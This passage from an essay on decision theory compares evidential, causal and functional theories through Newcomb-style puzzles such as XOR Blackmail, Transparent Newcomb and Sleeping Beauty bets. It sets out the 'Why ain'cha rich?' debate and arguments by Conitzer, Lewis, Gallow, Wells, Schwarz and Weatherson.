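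Conitzer attributes her mistake to selection bias. In the white room, she counts her winnings in black rooms as a reason to accept. But accepting in a black room loses money only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and seeing white has ruled that out. An evidential agent who opens the termite letter also reasons from an already selected sample.

The bookmaker does not need to know anything that Beauty doesn't. He could sleep, wake and forget when she does, and she could know his whole strategy in advance. She does not need to lose her memory either. Two psychological twins with a joint account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black ones, would lose in the same way.

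Beauty could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. Similarly, Beauty might know from a brain scan that room colour does not affect her decisions.

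*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which Conitzer co-wrote, nevertheless studies a form of EDT with this restriction. When its agent considers a different choice, she assumes that she would make it wherever she has exactly the same information, and she holds her other choices fixed. Under this theory, Beauty declines the bets on waking. John keeps his dollar when he sees a dim red light, because he treats his response to bright lights as fixed. The restriction makes EDT easier to defend in both cases, but it is awkward for an evidentialist to adopt. If she may ignore a strong correlation between her choices in white and black rooms, she needs to explain why she may not also ignore the correlation between paying and having a sound house.

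Conitzer accepts that his bets do not challenge all of EDT. In those bets an act is evidence about similar choices, whereas in XOR Blackmail and Newcomb's problem it is evidence about something in the agent's surroundings. An evidentialist might therefore give up the first kind of evidence and keep the second, though Conitzer is not sure this can be done coherently. The possibility of a sure loss also does not favour CDT in general, because Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, constructed a Dutch book against causal agents as well.

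### Replies to the charge

The ostrich comparison is the easiest part of Lewis's charge to answer. Ahmed defends the theory in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021). As Isaacs and Levinstein report, he favours reserving the comparison for theories that would have an agent manipulate her own beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes her think everything is fantastic. An evidential agent would not take the pill for that reason, since by her present probabilities it does not make good outcomes more likely. She does not deceive herself about the termites either, because if the letter-writer is infallible and she pays, she is right to conclude that her house is sound.

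Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT does not recommend such pills, and they do not want to argue about definitions. They object that John spends money on news about something he cannot influence. This objection does not depend on whether the news is true.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow (2020) distinguishes news about how good the agent's world is from news about how much her act would improve it, and argues that only the second kind should count. Deciding to pay gives the homeowner excellent news of the first kind but none of the second, because paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whether or not she has termites. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, deciding to go to Aleppo is evidence that Death will be there, and therefore that going would not help. So an agent can count some of the news her acts carry and still refuse to pay the letter-writer. An evidentialist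 would have to disagree with Gallow about what matters, since she wants a good outcome whether or not her act improves it.

A defender of EDT might instead object that we have no experience of predictors who can foresee strokes and slips of the hand, so our intuitions about how to answer their letters may be unreliable. This is reasonable up to a point, but an evidential agent with a 10% chance of termites also pays a letter-writer who is right only 51% of the time. And if intuitions about strange predictors are unreliable, she cannot use Newcomb's problem to support EDT.

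Torture avoids this objection but is more vulnerable to another. Suppose an evidential agent may choose only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that still look best to her on the assumption that she has decided on them. If John has decided to pay, he can infer that he also decides to pay in the other round. If he then failed to pay because of a slip, that inference would still hold and he would save a dollar, so paying is not ratifiable, while keeping his money is. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that such a requirement would plausibly change the verdict. They are sceptical of it because it sometimes forbids every available act, and they say their target is classic EDT.

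The requirement does not help with the termite letter if the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions. XOR Blackmail is therefore effective against a refined evidentialist because of the strange predictor that Isaacs and Levinstein wanted to do without. Torture is the stronger case against someone who accepts plain EDT but distrusts stories about predictors.

The tickle defence does not fail as obviously in Torture as Isaacs and Levinstein suggest. They argue that what matters is the choice John makes, not the beliefs and desires that lead to it. This is right as long as he is certain that his choices in the two rounds match, since his act then settles what he does in the other round. But they add that the case also works if he is less than certain. In that version, an unexpected choice in one round might tell him little about the other if he fully understood the beliefs and desires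 behind both choices.

### Choosing policies by the news they carry

An evidentialist can also avoid paying the letter-writer by choosing among policies before she observes anything. The same change resolves the other cases. John's chance of torture is 50% under either policy, so he keeps his dollar. Beauty's policy of accepting the bets on waking is worth −3, so she declines them.

Soares and Fallenstein recommend choosing policies because an agent that does so can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, when that is the best policy, but the reverse is not always possible. Some people sympathetic to EDT have moved in the same direction. A comment on the LessWrong post *an introduction to evidential decision theory* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suspects that attractive versions of EDT need something like following the policy the agent would have wanted to commit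 to from a position that "forgets" some of what she now knows.

The new theory is still evidential in that it uses ordinary conditional probabilities, but it drops the idea that an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she was going to perform. For an owner who has received the letter, learning that she was going to refuse to pay would be very bad news, because she would almost certainly have termites. Under the new theory she refuses anyway, because a policy of refusing would have been slightly better news before the letter came. The theory also requires her to leave the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb, so its answers to both problems differ from those of standard EDT and match those of UDT. It seems more accurate to call the theory a replacement for standard EDT than a clarification of it.

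Choosing policies also does not fully answer Lewis. It removes the correlation that the predictor creates by deciding who gets a letter, but it leaves any correlation that existed beforehand. If payers tend to be conscientious people who also look after their houses, a policy of paying can still be good news on balance. The evidential agent then adopts it, and again gives up money for a sign of something she cannot change.

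Some evidentialists would rather keep updating. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that certain rules for updating on one's own position have independent justification, and that if they combine badly with EDT, this is not in itself a reason to think the beliefs they produce are wrong. The post treats what to believe as a separate question from which decisions turn out well. An evidentialist who accepts this and adds no other restriction has to pay the termite letter-writer. She can say that "managing the news" describes her theory without refuting it, but then she also has to defend paying John's captors.

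## Third dispute: how to compare the agents' success

Nearly everyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), Ahmed and Price call this the best-known argument for EDT. Functional theorists also defend their theory by its results, and causal theorists have their own ways of measuring success. In Transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail, who does best depends on which agents we compare.

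### The taunt and the reply

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of the argument by Ahmed and Price. They argue that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing and that everyone can see this in advance, so a causal agent knowingly takes the option that does worse on average.

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Gibbard and Harper, who had concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

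Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), illustrates the reply with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue grows far richer, but only because of eye colour. Blue also wastes $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the neural property he rewards, not because they choose well.

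Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could devise a problem to reward any bad theory, even "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever option comes first alphabetically. But we already know that this rule does badly on almost every other problem, while the two sides still disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that Newcomb's predictor rewards a theory. He does not care how an agent reaches her decision, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. In Bluecomb, by contrast, Green could not get the million by choosing differently.

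*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) disputes the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. Jones can press button O, which pays $1,000, or button M, which pays nothing. A chip in his brain detects a pattern that must occur before he can choose M. If it occurs, a man named Black rigs the machine to pay an extra million whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, and that Black had made it impossible for him to press M without getting a million, so Jones did have an opportunity to get the million. This assumes that Black can remove an opportunity just by standing ready to intervene, as many philosophers believe about similar cases in the free will debate. The argument does not apply to open boxes, because someone who sees an empty box can take it alone and get nothing.

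Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must accept that a predictor can make irrational people rich. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave a million only for people who will make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational under EDT. The same reasoning applies if the irrational choice is two-boxing. If neither choice is irrational, he never leaves a million, so one-boxing wastes $1,000 and is irrational. The announcement therefore contradicts itself in every case. Lewis regretfully called the debate a standoff, because an evidential agent can never be sure, when she chooses, that only the irrational choice will bring riches.

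This proof relies on the box being opaque. Once an agent sees that box B is full, her choice gives her no evidence about its contents, so leaving the $1,000 is irrational under EDT. Yet the predictor in Transparent Newcomb makes people rich if he expects them to leave the $1,000. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, credits Gibbard and Harper with using such a case against evidential theorists.

### Everyone who faces the problem, or only those who see the same thing

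Suppose 2,000 people face Transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor. Half would take only box B if they saw it full, and half would take both boxes. Everyone takes the $1,000 if box B is empty. Then 990 of the one-boxers and ten of the two-boxers see a full box. Suppose another 2,000 people face XOR Blackmail with an infallible predictor. Half would pay, half would refuse, and a tenth of each group has termites. Then 900 payers and 100 refusers receive the letter.

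| | Everyone who faces the problem | Only those who see a full box or receive the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | one-boxers average $990,010, two-boxers $11,000 | one-boxers get $1,000,000, two-boxers $1,001,000 |
| XOR Blackmail | refusers lose $100,000 on average, payers $100,900 | refusers lose $1,000,000, payers $1,000 |

People who choose as UDT and FDT recommend do best in both problems if we compare everyone who faces each one, but those who choose as EDT recommends do best if we compare only people who have made the same observation. An evidential theorist who asks "Why ain'cha rich?" about the original Newcomb's problem does not have to specify a comparison, because nobody observes anything between the forecast and the choice. To defend her answers to these two problems, she has to compare only agents who have made the same observation.

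Neither comparison supports both of a causal theorist's answers. She needs to compare agents whose circumstances match in every way that their acts do not affect, including ways they cannot see. In Transparent Newcomb, it is enough to compare agents who see a full box. In XOR Blackmail, we must also separate agents whose houses have termites from those whose houses do not. The next table does this for people who receive letters from a 99% accurate predictor.

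| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | 1 person, who loses $1,001,000 | 99 people, who lose $1,000,000 each |
| No termites | 891 people, who lose $1,000 each | 9 people, who lose nothing |

In both rows refusers are $1,000 better off than payers, yet payers do far better overall because almost all of them have sound houses. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The causal theorist compares payers and refusers within each row, while the evidential theorist compares their totals because the agent does not know which row she is in.

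### The case for matching the evidence

Gallow's paper is a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, who have both played Newcomb's game on a television show. They have also played a version with transparent boxes, and each found the large box empty. A third contestant, Fred, found a million dollars in his large box and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees with Chloe that Fred chose badly. Chloe points out that he ended up richer than Erica, so if riches are a sign of rationality, Fred must have been rational.

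Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred knew that his box was full, while she knew that hers was empty. In the original problem, she and Chloe had the same evidence, so she thinks it fair to compare their winnings. Gallow notes that Ahmed took this view in his 2014 book.

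This restriction is principled, because a person deciding what to do wants to know how each act turns out for people in her position, and someone who sees a full box is in a different position from someone who sees an empty one. But the restriction weakens the taunt. Evidential agents who face Transparent Newcomb usually leave with $1,000, and one-boxers usually leave with a million. If a one-boxer asks an evidential agent why she isn't rich, the evidential agent has to give Lewis's answer, that no million was available when she chose.

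The comparison also leaves out most of the people who do badly. Among travellers who reach town in Parfit's Hitchhiker, those who keep their money are $1,000 richer than those who pay. But if the driver is 99% accurate, 990 of every 1,000 travellers who would keep it never reach town. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the desert is "stacked high with the corpses of such agents". An evidential theorist can reply that a traveller in town knows she did not die in the desert. Counting the dead does not settle whether that knowledge should affect her choice, because that depends on whether she should keep to the plan that was best before she had it.

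Chloe eventually proposes counting only what people's choices add to their fortunes, since nobody thinks an heir is a wise investor merely because he is rich. With a 90% accurate predictor, a one-boxer in the original Newcomb problem finds an average of $901,000 in the two boxes and leaves $1,000 of it, while a two-boxer finds an average of $101,000 and takes it all. By this standard, taking both boxes in Transparent Newcomb earns $1,000 and paying the letter-writer wastes $1,000, so CDT is right about both problems.

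The standard gives an awkward result in another of their games. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X get $10 on average, $10 less than Y would have brought them. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than X would have brought them on average. Chloe would therefore take X because it wastes less money, although people who take Y end up with twice as much on average. Erica finds this silly, but Chloe accepts that rational people can end up poorer.

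### The case for comparing dispositions

Yudkowsky and Soares compare everyone who faces the problem. They think this argument from utility gives their arguments from precommitment and the value of information their force. If binding or blindfolding ourselves really brought better results, they say, we would plausibly endorse doing it. They add that even followers of rival theories should be delighted if a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children adopted the correct theory and did worse.

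A causal theorist can grant that this would be good news about the daughter, just as blue eyes would be in Bluecomb. Which news is good also depends on what the parent already knows. A parent who has heard nothing about the daughter's house should hope that she would refuse the letter-writer. If the parent learns that the letter has arrived, the best news is that she is going to pay, because then her house is sound. The parent's judgment supports FDT in both problems only if the parent makes it before learning what the daughter has seen.

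Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's dispositions when asking what kind of agent an engineer should build. But he does not conclude that FDT is correct, or even that the engineer should use it. For a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares about others. If it were also somewhat vengeful, blackmailers would leave it alone, as they would an FDT agent. His agent would still take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

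### Fair problems

No theory can do best everywhere, because someone could always pay people not to follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim for FDT to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. A problem is unfair if it gives a million to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take two boxes in some other problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do. They report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

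The definition needs some interpretation to cover these two problems. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent who sees an empty box has lost a million because of what she would have done with a full one, so "behaviour" has to include what she would do in situations that never arise. In XOR Blackmail, the agent's losses depend mostly on whether her house has termites, which is not part of her behaviour, so we also have to allow for chance events that are equally likely whatever her disposition.

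Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a harder case, in which someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. If the copy goes left, everyone who goes left loses. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the game seems to meet the definition. But Fiona always loses because she always acts as her copy does, while agents who follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair to her. To compare her with Carl, their causal agent, they would have Carl play against a copy of himself. But they don't know a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

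Schwarz objects that "depends on" has no neutral meaning here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent cannot affect. He acknowledges a third reading on which FDT does best in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks FDT's defenders have tailored that reading to their theory.

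Schwarz also points out that an agent who is already facing a blackmailer or a full box does better under CDT than under FDT. A commenter on his post replied that if the predictor is perfect, these agents could never be in those situations. If the predictor is fallible, the situations are possible but less likely than the ones in which FDT does better, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a whole population, but he prefers to judge a theory by how well its followers do in many different problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he said he could not prove it was the right one.

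This test favours CDT as much as the notion of a fair problem favours FDT. If we ignore how an agent came to see a full box, we hold the million fixed while comparing her acts, as a causal theorist does when she chooses. The reader's test weights situations by how often each kind of agent gets into them, as an updateless agent does when she compares policies.

Schwarz's Procreation case shows the same disagreement without any boxes. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Under FDT he should have the child, since he might not exist if FDT had recommended staying childless. A causal agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

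Some defenders of FDT reply that the two sons face different problems, because only the FDT agent shares his father's theory. If each father had followed his son's theory, the causal agent's father would probably have stayed childless too. Changing the case this way is like having Carl play against his own copy. The change restores FDT's advantage only if we count the sons who were never born. Among the sons who exist, the causal agents are happier, just as two-boxers are richer among the agents who see a full box.

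### Equal opportunities

Wells accepts that riches can be a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. To use this against EDT, he constructed a case called Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must take the box, and she can either pay $3,000 for it or have it for free. After the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light:

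| | He expects her to pay for the box | He expects her to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | a second coin decides | light on |
| Invoice | light off | a second coin decides |

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If an evidential agent sees the light on, paying for the box means it contains the cheque, so she would gain $3,000. Taking it for free means only a two-thirds chance of the cheque, for an expected gain of $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free, so she pays again. But before looking, she expects to lose $2,000 by paying for the box and to gain $1,000 by taking it for free. She therefore pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free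 whatever the light shows and gains $1,000 on average.

XOR Blackmail has much the same structure, with termites instead of the invoice and a letter instead of the light. We can add Wells's earlier choice by offering the agent Demski's spam filter for $500 before any letter arrives. With a 10% chance of termites and an infallible predictor, the filter is worth $900 to an evidential agent, so she buys it and expects to lose $100,500. A causal agent would refuse to pay the blackmailer anyway, so she keeps the $500 and expects to lose $100,000. The evidential agent cannot explain the difference by what each has observed, since neither has received a letter, and their houses are equally likely to have termites.

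The evidential agent might say that she did worse only because she could not bind herself to ignore the letter. Wells considers a similar defence and replies that causal agents cannot bind themselves either, so this shared inability cannot explain why evidential agents do worse. Isaacs and Levinstein say that their Torture case also reveals a flaw in the "Why ain'cha rich?" defence of EDT.

Ahmed, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each, though the evidential agents typically have better opportunities. He also gives a case in which causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential agents and end up poorer. As Weatherson reports the objection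 to Wells, the two agents have different evidence from the start, because an evidential agent knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light and a causal agent knows that she will follow CDT.

Weatherson doubts that this rescues the argument for EDT. In the original Newcomb's problem, a causal agent thinks the opaque box is empty and an evidential agent thinks it is full, because each knows how she chooses. If such differences make a comparison unfair, "Why ain'cha rich?" fails in the very case it was meant for. An evidential theorist could reply that the agents in Newcomb's problem might be equally unsure of their choice until they make it, whereas Wells's agents already expect to make different later choices when they make the earlier one. But the causal and evidential agents could be equally unsure only if they didn't yet know which theory they would follow.

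### A theory for every game

Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories there are cases in which each does better than the other. His own example involves an agent, whom he calls Chooser, and a very accurate predictor, whom he calls Demon. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon knows Chooser's policy but not how the coin landed. He hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails, and he guesses at random if it tells him nothing. Chooser's payoffs are

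| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, an evidential Chooser expects 44 if she says Down and an average of 34 if she says Up, so she says Down. Her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42. Under Gallow's version of causal decision theory, Chooser says Up after tails too, which means Demon has to guess at random and Chooser averages 127. Some other causal theories agree with EDT here, so Weatherson does not present this as a victory for CDT in general.

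He designed the case to avoid Ahmed's complaint about Wells. After tails, all Choosers have the same evidence and believe the same things about what they would have done after heads. An evidential theorist could still insist on comparing only the Choosers who saw tails. In that group, those who say Down do better, by 44 to 34. She would then be defending herself as she does in Transparent Newcomb, by leaving out the money a different disposition would have brought her in another situation.

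Weatherson next replaces the 400 with a variable *x*. Gallow's agent then averages (108 + *x*)/4, which is less than the evidential agent's 42 if *x* is below 60. Changing *x* doesn't change either agent's choice as long as *x* stays positive, because both say Up after heads and neither considers *x* after tails. So which theory does better depends on a number that is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently use "Why ain'cha rich?".

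An updateless agent does take *x* into account. She says Up after tails if *x* is above 60 and Down if it is below, so she gets the better average either way. Weatherson says that nothing in his paper counts against defenders of theories like FDT using such arguments. He thinks there are other arguments against those theories, especially in cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.
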